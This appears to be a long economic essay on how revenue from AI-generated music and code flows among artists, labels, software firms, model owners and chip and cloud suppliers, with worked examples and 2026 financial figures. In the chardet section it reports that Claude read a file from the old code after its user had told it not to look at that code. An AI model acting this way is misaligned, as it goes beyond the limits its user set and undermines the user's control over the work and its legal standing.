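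Musicians may receive little of the money that the labels win. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over AI settlement money in June 2026. Warner's chief executive and a senior Universal executive have promised that artists can choose whether AI-generated songs use their music, but that promise may not cover training AI models. In the newsletter AI Musicpreneur, *top 5 ai music news apr 27th may 3rd 2026* (2026) quotes the attorney Jason Boyarski, who says some labels hold that they "technically don't need special approvals to train".

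### Why the labels want songs to stay inside

If a subscriber downloads a dance track from a music generator, uploads it to the streaming service in the example and gets 100,000 plays, they collect $275 that would otherwise have gone to labels and artists. If the generator does not allow downloads, the track does not enter the royalty pool. Listeners have to play it in the generator's own app, where the company can count the plays, charge for them and pass a share to the labels.

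A closed service gives the company that runs the generator a kind of control over songs that copyright law denies to everyone, because strangers can't copy a song without its file. ProCD's online listings worked the same way. Copyright would give control of a song to the person who made it, but here the company controls every song, and users can't take their own work to a competitor.

Copyright law also gives the company less help if someone breaks its digital locks, because the US ban on breaking locks on copyrighted works does not cover unowned songs. Anyone can record what comes out of a loudspeaker, and Suno's use of YT-DLP shows how easily people can take audio from a service meant only for listening. But if a remix contains part of a real recording, the label still owns that part and can sue over copies.

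Competition also limits this control. People who generate songs to sell will leave a closed service for one that allows downloads, if one exists. The labels therefore have a reason to seek similar restrictions on every generator, and the lawsuits give them a way to do it. Someone who only wants a birthday song for a friend may not mind the restriction if sharing a link is enough.

### Who has the money so far

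Suno seems to have gained the most in revenue. It had about $200 million in annual revenue in November 2025, when investors valued it at $2.45 billion. If AI tracks accounted for 1 per cent of Spotify's $10 billion payout before Spotify excluded the 85 per cent of their plays that were fake, their uploaders would collect roughly $15 million a year. The comparison is rough because nobody has published Spotify's AI share and Suno's tracks also earn money elsewhere, but Suno's revenue is far larger.

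Suno collects its subscription fee before anyone hears the song. An uploader who pays $10 a month needs more than 3,600 plays a month to recover it, and most of the tracks on Tidal had no plays. Distributors that charge by the year also earn the same whether or not anyone listens. Many Suno users presumably never upload anything and pay because they enjoy making songs, so they have little use for copyright.

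Suno may not keep its gains, because it has to pay for computing, licences and lawyers, and could owe damages. Some of its revenue already goes to Warner. Universal and Warner probably receive more from their settlements than they lose from a small fall in their share of the streaming pool, but they haven't published the amounts. Sony has gone longer without settlement income because it hopes for a better result in court.

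Streaming services have gained little from AI music. They pay to store and check millions of tracks that hardly anyone plays, and their subscription revenue does not rise when uploads do. Deezer earns something by licensing its detection software. Listeners pay the same subscription as before for a larger catalogue, and many do not want the additions. Net interest in AI music fell from −13 per cent in May 2025 to −20 per cent in November, according to a Luminate study covered in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

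The labels have been able to demand money because they own the recordings that Suno and Udio trained on. They would have the same claim even if the law protected generated songs.

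## Software: who earns when code is written by models

Most people who use a program never see its code, which makes the code harder to copy than a song. This secrecy protects a lot of income now that AI models write much of the code that firms sell. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that its Claude models had written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. According to a Chinese market note on the filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

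The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) argued that a program written entirely by prompting might have no copyright. But some of that 90 per cent may still have a human author, because engineers correct what a model writes and decide how the parts fit together.

Suppose people wrote 10,000 of a program's 100,000 lines and a model wrote the rest. A rival that obtained the code could copy the model's lines and have a model replace the human-written ones. But it would struggle to tell which lines people had written.

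### What a software firm's customers pay for

Suppose a firm sells till software to 1,000 cafés for $50 a month each, or $600,000 a year. The program runs on the firm's servers, so the cafés never receive the code. The firm also stores each café's sales records and answers the phone when a till stops working on a Saturday.

Even if a rival gets the code, a café that switches spends $300 of staff time moving its records and learning the new till. The rival has to charge $25 a month less for a year just to make up for that. In Yang and Zhang's model, φ would be close to 1 for the original firm under any copyright law, because the firm collects nearly as much without copyright as with it.

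Cheap code threatens software sellers more than the loss of copyright does. Suppose a till program cost $300,000 to write by hand. Copyright stops a rival from copying it but not from writing another program that does the same job, so it never kept out a rival willing to spend $300,000. If a model cuts the cost of writing a new program to $20,000, copying saves a rival only $20,000. AI has then removed $280,000 of the obstacle under any copyright law, and denying copyright to code without a human author can remove only the remaining $20,000.

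Copyright matters more for software that customers install on their own devices, because a pirate can copy the whole program without understanding the code. A game usually contains drawings, music and characters as well as code. If people made those, copying the game infringes copyright even if a model wrote all the code. A $30 program that renames files in bulk contains little except code. If it has 1,000 buyers a year, free copies could cost the seller most of its $30,000 in annual revenue.

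### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, runs on developers' own computers. Anthropic distributes it in a compressed form that is very hard for people to read, but on 31 March 2026 the company accidentally published a file that let anyone recover the original code. According to The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* (2026), the file exposed 512,000 lines of code, including 44 finished features that Anthropic had not yet released. Within hours, people had copied the code to more than 8,100 GitHub repositories.

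US law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove copies without going to court, and Anthropic used this procedure to clear the leaked code from GitHub. gentic.news reports that some of the removal notices covered code that Anthropic had published deliberately. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, withdrew most of the notices, leaving only those against one repository and 96 copies of it.

The procedure is available only for copyright, and Anthropic's staff had cast doubt on whether the company held a copyright in Claude Code. Its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, had described the program as "being entirely written by Claude". Mondaq's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright* concludes that Anthropic may still have a valid claim, "but with significant caveats". That seems right for direct copies, because if Anthropic's engineers wrote or reworked even a modest part of the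 program, anyone who copied all of it copied that part too. Anthropic does not seem to have had to prove this in court.

Anthropic had a weaker position against a rewrite. The Korean developer Sigrid Jin quickly produced Claw-Code, a Python version of Claude Code, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. The repository collected 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in a day, which O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* calls the fastest in the site's history. A copyright owner can forbid translations as well as copies. With a clear copyright in the original, Anthropic could have argued that Claw-Code was a translation, but it could not argue this about any part it didn't own.

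The leak gave rivals a look at Anthropic's designs and plans. It probably cost the company little revenue directly, because Claude Code needs a model to run and customers pay for the model's answers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of the enterprise coding market at 54 per cent. In the third quarter, Anthropic's total revenue grew by 45 per cent to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that growth disappointing and blamed the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'.

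### What a coding tool keeps

Model owners make some coding tools, such as Claude Code. Independent firms buy access to models and resell it inside their own software. Their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, depends on what the model owners charge.

Suppose an independent company sells a coding tool to developers for $20 a month. Out of ten customers, five use $4 of model access each, four use $12 each and one uses $50. The company collects $200 and pays the model owner $118. Suppose the model owner also sells a similar tool at the same price, and spends 60 cents to provide each dollar's worth of model access.

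| | Independent tool | Model owner's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from ten developers | $200 | $200 |
| Cost of running the models | $118 | $71 |
| Left over | $82 (41%) | $129 (65%) |
| Left over if one $12 user becomes a $50 user | $44 (22%) | $106 (53%) |

The independent tool's maker loses almost half its margin when a single customer starts to use the tool heavily. It can limit use, charge per request, send easy requests to a cheaper model, or switch to another model owner whose models are about equally good. Investors in model owners also worry that large customers can leave. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists the volatility of large customers among the risks in Anthropic's filing.

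The figures in the table are the same whether or not developers own their code, provided that they keep subscribing. Most programmers who write code for an employer's servers would keep subscribing. Someone who makes a living selling a $30 file-renaming program might cancel, like the illustrator whose pictures no longer cover the subscription. If one developer in ten sells programs of that kind and half of those cancel, the tool loses 5 per cent of its subscribers. That loss is much smaller than in the earlier single-seller example, which assumed that every user sold what they made.

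Model owners don't keep most of what they collect either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 per cent, so about $1.8 billion of its $16.8 billion in revenue remained after costs such as computing and staff.

### Licences that require sharing

Anyone may read, change and pass on the code of open-source software. Its authors usually keep the copyright and grant these permissions through a licence. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than a copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, let people distribute a changed version only if they share its code on the same terms. The LGPL is a milder copyleft licence that lets a program use an LGPL component without becoming subject to the LGPL itself.

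Copyleft depends on copyright, because people who could copy the code freely would not need the licence and could ignore its conditions. AI-written contributions therefore weaken it. If volunteers replaced 60,000 lines of a GPL program with purely AI-written ones, a company could take those lines, improve them and keep the result secret, which the GPL exists to prevent.

A model can also rewrite a whole project. Chardet is a component that detects which character set a text uses, such as one for Japanese or Russian. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, adapting code from Mozilla, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. Its licence kept it out of Python's standard library, the set of components that comes with the language. In early 2026 Blanchard had Claude write a replacement from scratch. It took five days, and he estimated that writing it by hand would have taken months.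 He published it as chardet 7 under the MIT licence, and Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard defends the new version with tests that anyone can repeat, since the code of both versions is public. A plagiarism detector used by universities found an average similarity of 0.04 per cent between versions 6 and 7, compared with more than 80 per cent for most pairs of consecutive older versions. None of Pilgrim's lines survive. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel and chose the result with the highest confidence, while the new one eliminates candidates in a series of steps.

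The process was less independent of the old code than the result was. Claude's training data included chardet, and Claude could describe the old design from memory, with some errors. Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code, but two days after writing the detection engine, Claude read a 567-line file from version 6 while adding compatibility features. By Blanchard's count, he had written 510 of those lines and Pilgrim 32.

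Corbet (2026) explains in *The relicensing of chardet* why a low similarity score cannot settle the matter. If a model translated chardet into the programming language Lisp, the two texts would have little in common, but most people would still regard the translation as derived from the original. Blanchard's evidence about the new design answers part of that objection, because a translation would have kept the old design. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7 to use the LGPL, and noted that nobody had identified any protected material from the old versions in it. On the evidence so far, Blanchard has the better case, though no court has ruled on a rewrite by AI.

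The maintainer of chardet may own very little of version 7. Claude wrote the code to his specifications, so he may not have the copyright he would need to enforce even the MIT licence's notice requirement. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 March he switched to 0BSD, which has no conditions, and explained that this avoids the question of whether anyone can own AI-generated code.

### Who gains from a rewrite

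Chardet was free before and after the rewrite, but some companies make money from copyleft. The owner of the database MySQL, for instance, offers it free under the GPL and sells commercial licences to companies that want to keep their own code secret.

Suppose a smaller database company sells 100 such exceptions at $10,000 a year each, for $1 million a year. A customer then finds that a model can write a replacement for $5,000, of which $2,000 goes to the model owner.

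| What happens | Database company | First customer to rewrite | Other 99 customers | Model owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rewrite the program cheaply | Earns $1 million a year | Pays $10,000 a year | Pay $10,000 a year each | Earns nothing |
| One customer rewrites it and can own the result | Loses most of its sales | Sells copies for just under $5,000 each | Pay just under $5,000 once | Earns $2,000 |
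| One customer publishes a rewrite that nobody owns | Loses most of its sales | Pays $5,000 | Copy it for nothing | Earns $2,000 |
| Each customer makes a private rewrite | Loses most of its sales | Pays $5,000 | Pay $5,000 each | Earns $200,000 |

The database company loses under every version of the law on AI output, because its customers can rewrite the software cheaply. Copyright affects only whether the first customer to do so can sell the rewrite to the other 99, for up to about $495,000 in total, or they get it free. The model owner earns the most if every customer keeps its rewrite private, much as it did when the cafés could not find each other's croissant pictures.

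Large programs are harder to rewrite than this example suggests. Chardet 7 has about 4,000 lines of Python, while a commercial database can have millions, and its customers also want support if it loses their data. But Willison notes that coding agents can now do a version of this kind of rewrite in hours, and small components are the most exposed to such rewrites.

Open-source authors have had some success with contract claims against the makers of coding tools. Programmers sued GitHub and OpenAI because GitHub's assistant, Copilot, generated code without the credit that open-source licences require. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the judge dismissed their claims under the law against removing copyright information, but let them pursue a claim for breach of the licences. The programmers appealed the dismissal, and in February 2026 the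 appeal judges questioned where the legal limits should be, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026).

### What happens to maintainers' income

Most open-source maintainers earn nothing from selling licence exceptions. They give their work away under permissive licences and earn money from the attention it brings, for example through consulting or paid extras. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI agents take that attention away. In vibe coding, a person tells an AI agent what a program should do and lets it choose and assemble the components, often without reading the code.

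In the model, developers pay to write a component, learn its quality, and publish it if the reward from its users covers the cost of publishing and maintaining it. Only direct users bring a reward, because people who go through an agent never see the documentation. If agents handle a share v of all use, the reward falls to (1 − v) times its former level. But AI also makes new software cheaper to write, partly because existing components become easier to use.

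Koren and colleagues took the model's main values from earlier studies and used v = 0.7 as their example, which lowers development costs by about 12 per cent. The table uses their formulas and preferred values, with θ, which measures how easily people switch between direct use and AI, set at 3. It compares the case where only developers use AI to build components with the case where users also rely on agents.

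| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | Users rely on agents too |
|---|---|---|
| Components written | Up 16% | Down 74% |
| Components published | No change | Down 70% |
| Average quality of those published | Up 5% | Down 5% |
| Benefit to users | Up 5% | Down 36% |

The number of developers writing components would hold steady only if the reward per user fell by no more than 11 per cent. If all of a maintainer's income comes from attention, the reward falls by 70 per cent. Koren and his co-authors calculate that people who go through agents would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much as direct users to keep the number of developers from falling.

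The paper's main example is Tailwind, a popular free toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent, even though more people than ever were using the toolkit. A study in the paper found that access to ChatGPT cut activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by about 25 per cent within six months.

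The predicted collapse depends heavily on the assumption that maintainers earn only from attention. The paper cites an estimate that large enterprises accounted for 69 per cent of spending on open-source services in 2022, and their contracts may not depend on who reads the documentation. If 69 per cent of maintainers' rewards did not depend on attention, the same formulas would give a fall of 22 per cent in the reward per user and of about 14 per cent in the number of components written, instead of 74 per cent. But the 69 per cent covers only paid services, not the reputation or job offers that reward many volunteers, so the true fall in components could lie anywhere between 14 and 74 per cent.

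The model also holds the cost of publishing and maintaining a component fixed, although agents can write documentation and fix bugs. The number of published components is proportional to the reward divided by this cost, so if AI halved the cost, the number would fall by 40 per cent instead of 70.

Copyright in AI-written code would not bring readers back to Tailwind's documentation. Tailwind's own copyright doesn't help either, because its permissive licence already lets AI agents use the toolkit for free. Koren and colleagues propose that AI platforms share subscription revenue with maintainers based on which components the platforms' agents load, as Spotify shares revenue based on plays, but maintainers who use permissive licences have no legal power to demand this.

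### Which software earnings depend on copyright

| Source of income | Why customers pay | Loss if a model wrote the code and nobody owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the seller's servers | They can't get the code, and switching is a nuisance | Small |
| Installed program that is mostly code | Copying it would be illegal | Large |
| Game with human-made art and music | Copying it would be illegal | Small, because the art and music are still protected |
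| Exceptions to a copyleft licence | They want to keep their own changes secret | Large |
| Paid extras for a free component | They notice the extras when they read the documentation | None |
| Coding tools and access to models | They want more code | Small, unless they sell installed programs |

A freelance programmer's fee falls between these cases because the client usually expects to own the code. A client that runs the code on its own servers loses little if it doesn't own it, but a start-up that hopes to be bought may lose more, because the buyer's lawyers will ask what it owns. Still, if the buyer could have a model write the same program for $20,000, it has little reason to cut a $10 million offer by more than that.

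Nobody seems to have measured how much software revenue falls in each row. Hosted software had been replacing installed software for years before models could write code, so the share exposed to copying was probably already shrinking. The lack of copyright gives sellers of installed programs another reason to move to servers. If the seller of the $30 file-renaming program turns it into a web service at $3 a month and pays a cloud company 50 cents a month per customer to run it, strangers can no longer copy the program. The cloud company, which used to earn nothing from it, now collects $6 a year per customer.

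## Model owners and compute holders

The designer's $30 subscription, the developer's $20 coding tool and the cloud company's $6 a year from the file-renaming program all bring money to the top of the chain. Model owners there compete with one another and with free models, and they rent computing power from companies that can't meet demand.

### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated in September 2026 that AI gets about 13 times cheaper every year. Epoch took five tests covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, and worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science,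 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for four hundredths of a cent. Across the tests, the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold drop each year.

Most of that gain has gone to buyers. An answer that cost a buyer $1 a year ago now costs about 8 cents. The buyer saves about 92 cents, while the seller could keep at most 8 even if its own costs had dropped to zero. Few customers see their bills shrink that much, though, because they move to better models or ask for more. A roaster that paid $30 a month for an image tool last year may well still pay $30 and get better pictures.

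The price of a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something no other model can do, until competition and better technology bring the price down. At the early rate, an answer that sells for $1 on release sells for 34 cents after three months and 12 cents after six. To keep charging $1, a model owner has to keep releasing models that are ahead of everyone else's.

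Test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in real work, where people also pay for retries and for someone to check the result. Companies can also sell below cost while investors cover the difference. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. To break even on the same sales, Anthropic would have needed to charge a little more than twice as much. Even a subsidy that large can't explain much of a 13-fold fall that repeats every year.

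Other estimates of how fast prices fall differ, depending on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year. To try to separate the causes, it also looks only at models that anyone may host, where competition should already have squeezed profits, and adjusts for cheaper hardware. The remaining fall is about threefold a year, which the paper attributes to better algorithms. Improvements in algorithms and hardware don't depend on who owns a generated picture.

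### Training on a rival's output

Competitors can close a gap faster by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It works roughly like this:

1. A developer collects a large number of questions, such as a million programming tasks.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
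4. It trains its own model, called the student, by adjusting the student's parameters until its answers to those questions resemble the teacher's.
5. It tests the student on new questions and collects more answers in the subjects where it does badly.

The think tank Bruegel (2025) explained that small models learn more efficiently when they are trained on questions together with the logical steps to their answers. It expected this to strengthen price competition and tighten AI firms' margins, although specialised models could still fetch premium prices.

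To train its own model, the developer needs only the teacher model's answers, which it can buy. At 2 cents each, a million answers cost $20,000. The model owner keeps the teacher's parameters on its own servers.

A model's answers have no copyright, so the model owner has to rely on its terms of service, which ban using the answers to build rival models. A developer who collects answers that other users have posted online never accepted those terms. A developer who opens an account and uses the answers to build a rival model does breach them, but the model owner has to identify the developer and may then have to sue a company in another country.

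Model owners therefore depend more on controlling access than on the courts. They can limit how many questions an account may ask, check customers' identities, block whole countries and show only a summary of a model's reasoning. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers.

The known disputes have followed this pattern. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had found signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic announced better detection and stricter account checks in response, but no lawsuit. At 2 cents each, 16 million exchanges would have cost $320,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

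Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic's stock-market filing lists distillation as a business risk because it could let competitors launch similar products at lower cost and without Anthropic's safety controls. The filing also describes the model's parameters as a target for state-sponsored theft. Stealing them would be a crime whatever copyright law applied.

Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to train and earns $300 million a month above its running costs until a rival matches it, then only covers those costs. A six-month lead brings in $1.8 billion, for a profit of $800 million. If distillation cuts the lead to four months, the model brings in $1.2 billion and the profit falls to $200 million. The company loses three-quarters of its profit when its lead shrinks by a third, because the training cost stays the same.

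The rule that leaves the roaster without a copyright also weakens the model owner, which cannot sue a rival it has no contract with. Copyright in AI output would not solve this problem by itself, because the usual terms of service assign the model owner's rights in each answer to the user who asked for it. A distiller with an account would own the answers it had collected. To prevent this, the model owner would have to keep the copyright and license the answers to its customers, and a business that wants to own its advertisements might then choose another supplier. The model owner would also have to persuade a court that training on its answers was not fair use, although model owners defend their own training on other people's work as fair use.

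### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, so the developer gives up the control over access that protects a closed model. Any company with suitable chips can sell answers from an open-weight model. Companies hosting the same model compete mostly on price and speed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer chooses, the number of companies hosting models rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of that year, and some open-weight models had more than 20 hosts.

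The best open-weight models are close behind the closed ones. According to *Data Insights*, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and computer-security skills in October 2026 matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best models that could run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less.

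Freely available models limit what the owner of a closed model can charge for older capabilities. If a freely available model can write a decent product description for a tenth of a cent, few customers will pay 10 cents for a similar one. A customer who wants a model to rewrite a large program may still pay much more for the newest one, because a failed attempt wastes a day.

The evidence on how many customers have switched looks contradictory. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Chinese-built models, many of them open-weight, have handled at least 30 per cent of the work that American companies send through OpenRouter each week since February 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. Those models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones. But Fortune (2026) found that only 3.6 per cent of businesses using the payments company Ramp bought open-source or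 Chinese models.

Both figures can be accurate. Companies use OpenRouter to shop around, so its customers are the most likely to pick a cheaper model. OpenRouter's figure also measures the amount of work, while Ramp's counts businesses, so a few heavy users would raise OpenRouter's figure much more than Ramp's. A company that runs an open-weight model through its usual cloud supplier may appear in Ramp's data only as a customer of that supplier. Ramp's data is probably the better guide to what an ordinary firm buys.

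Cheap models can hold prices down even if few people buy them, as with the Bangladeshi freelancer whose client said AI could do the job. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen by 38 per cent since 1 August. According to Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and its mid-range model but not of its most capable one, as one would expect if rivals could match only the cheaper models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by 52 per cent instead of 47.

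The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that people exaggerate the threat from open models, because the leading companies' own models also get cheaper at any given level of performance. That is a good reason to expect the leaders to keep their customers, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep their margins, since they keep customers partly by charging less.

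### Where Anthropic's revenue goes

Anthropic's filings are the clearest source on a model owner's costs. The first version left out full results for the third quarter of 2026, which the company added on 2 November. The table combines figures from Nolan, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and the investment research site Sacra.

| Anthropic in 2026 | April to June | July to September |
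|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | About $5.6 billion | About $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from one quarter to the next, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The adjusted margin, which excludes pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, was 15 per cent, higher than the 11 per cent the press reported before the amendment. Adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion, only some $350 million more than in the second quarter.

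Some of the compute bill pays for research and for training future models. Before the public filing, PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, which deducts only the cost of serving customers, was about 44 per cent in the second quarter. That looks low, because Anthropic had 52 per cent of its revenue left after paying for all its computing, including research. The estimate could be right if Anthropic has large serving costs besides compute, such as payments to companies that resell its models.

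Anthropic is in much better financial shape than it was in 2025. Mowshowitz calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge for convertible notes that had become more valuable.

Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on the donations charge and on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. If the extra cost is 50 per cent, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract, and the other $1.7 billion was a premium for getting it quickly. That premium would equal a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. Compute holders collected the premium because Anthropic's customers wanted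 more than its existing chips could deliver.

Anthropic has responded by signing longer contracts. Its commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion, which Rijo says it will spend over the next two decades. Spread evenly, that would be $45 billion a year, about two-thirds of what Anthropic currently earns in a year. About $121 billion of the total will go to Google's cloud business, so Google, a rival model owner, collects money from Anthropic even when customers choose Claude over Gemini.

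OpenAI has published less. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026), OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of over $40 billion a year by August 2026, compared with a reported $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend approximately $50 billion on compute in 2026. A full year at the August rate would bring in about 80 cents for every dollar of planned compute spending. The comparison with Anthropic's $1.72 is rough, since OpenAI's sales were below the August rate early in the year and may be above it by the end. OpenAI also started with more computing power than Anthropic and can use the surplus for research.

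In September, OpenAI had long-term commitments of $750 billion and Anthropic had $517 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic's total has since passed $750 billion. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's compute spending in all of 2023 at $433 million, less than it now spends in a week.

### When scarce chips earn a rent

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and then $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner has to recover the $38 billion over five years because chips age quickly, it needs $8.5 billion a year before interest, of which $7.6 billion recovers the initial investment and $0.9 billion covers running costs. Its actual revenue depends on how much other capacity is available.

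| Market for computing power | Customers pay per year | Owner's result after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | $13 billion | $4.5 billion gain, most of it rent |
| Enough capacity for everyone | $8.5 billion | Covers its costs |
| Too much capacity | $3 billion | $5.5 billion loss |

In a shortage, customers bid against each other and the owner earns a rent. That rent leads other companies to build more data centres, and it shrinks as they open. If they build too many, the price can fall well below $8.5 billion, because an owner that has already spent the $38 billion would rather accept $3 billion than switch the chips off and earn nothing.

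The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. But spending on compute has grown faster at the leading developers, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Other companies buy chips too, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading AI developers. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described an industry that could not buy enough computing, although the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. The price per unit of computing was falling, but usage grew faster. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

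The rent could end sooner than these growth rates imply if existing chips can do more work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Rents could also outlast the shortage. If Anthropic has agreed to pay today's prices for ten years and market prices halve in the third year, the compute holder keeps collecting the difference, and Anthropic has a cost that a new competitor does not.

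Data-centre owners pay much of their income to chipmakers. Epoch AI found in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reported an operating profit of 63 per cent of revenue for the quarter to October 2025, and the memory maker SK Hynix reported 47 per cent for the third quarter of that year. Both figures are a year old, but they are far above Anthropic's adjusted 15 per cent.

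An AI chip needs very fast memory beside it to hold the model while it runs. By May 2026 this memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Suppose a chip sells for $40,000 and contains $8,000 of components, including $5,000 of memory. If the price of memory doubles, the memory maker collects another $5,000 per chip, and the chip designer must either make $5,000 less on each chip or raise its price to $45,000.

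Phones and AI chips need memory from the same manufacturers. If orders for AI chips push up the price of memory, phone buyers pay part of the rent even if they never use an AI model.

### Market shares and close rivals

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and one split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

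Nobody publishes complete market shares for AI models, partly because Google's income from models is mixed with its income from advertising and cloud services. But the annual revenue rates of Anthropic ($65 billion) and OpenAI ($40 billion) alone push the index above 1,800 unless all other model owners together earn more than about $75 billion. Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of the six leading Chinese AI firms at about a tenth of the pair's combined total, or some $10 billion, so Google and the rest would have to earn more than about $65 billion to keep the index below that level.

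Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29 per cent of the cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 and Google 13. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares. These three contribute 1,410, and the many small providers add little. The figures cover all cloud computing, so the market for AI computing alone may look different. Nvidia's chips made up more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026, which gives an index of at least 3,600 before counting any other firm. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory, and a market with only three firms has an index of at least 3,333.

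| Layer | Concentration index | How close the rivals are |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Probably above 1,800 | Several companies are nearly tied, and free models trail by months |
| Cloud computing | Somewhat above 1,400 | Services are similar, but moving takes time and spare capacity is short |
| AI chips | At least 3,600 | Google's chips are growing fast, but many customers' software is written for Nvidia's |
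| Fast memory | At least 3,333 | Products are similar, but buyers have only three main suppliers |

Two companies collect most of the reported money for models, yet competing models are close in quality. On the Arena website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI (2026) lists the ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI and 1,424 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under the usual chess formula, Anthropic's answer wins about 53 per cent of the time against OpenAI's and about 61 per cent of the time against DeepSeek's.

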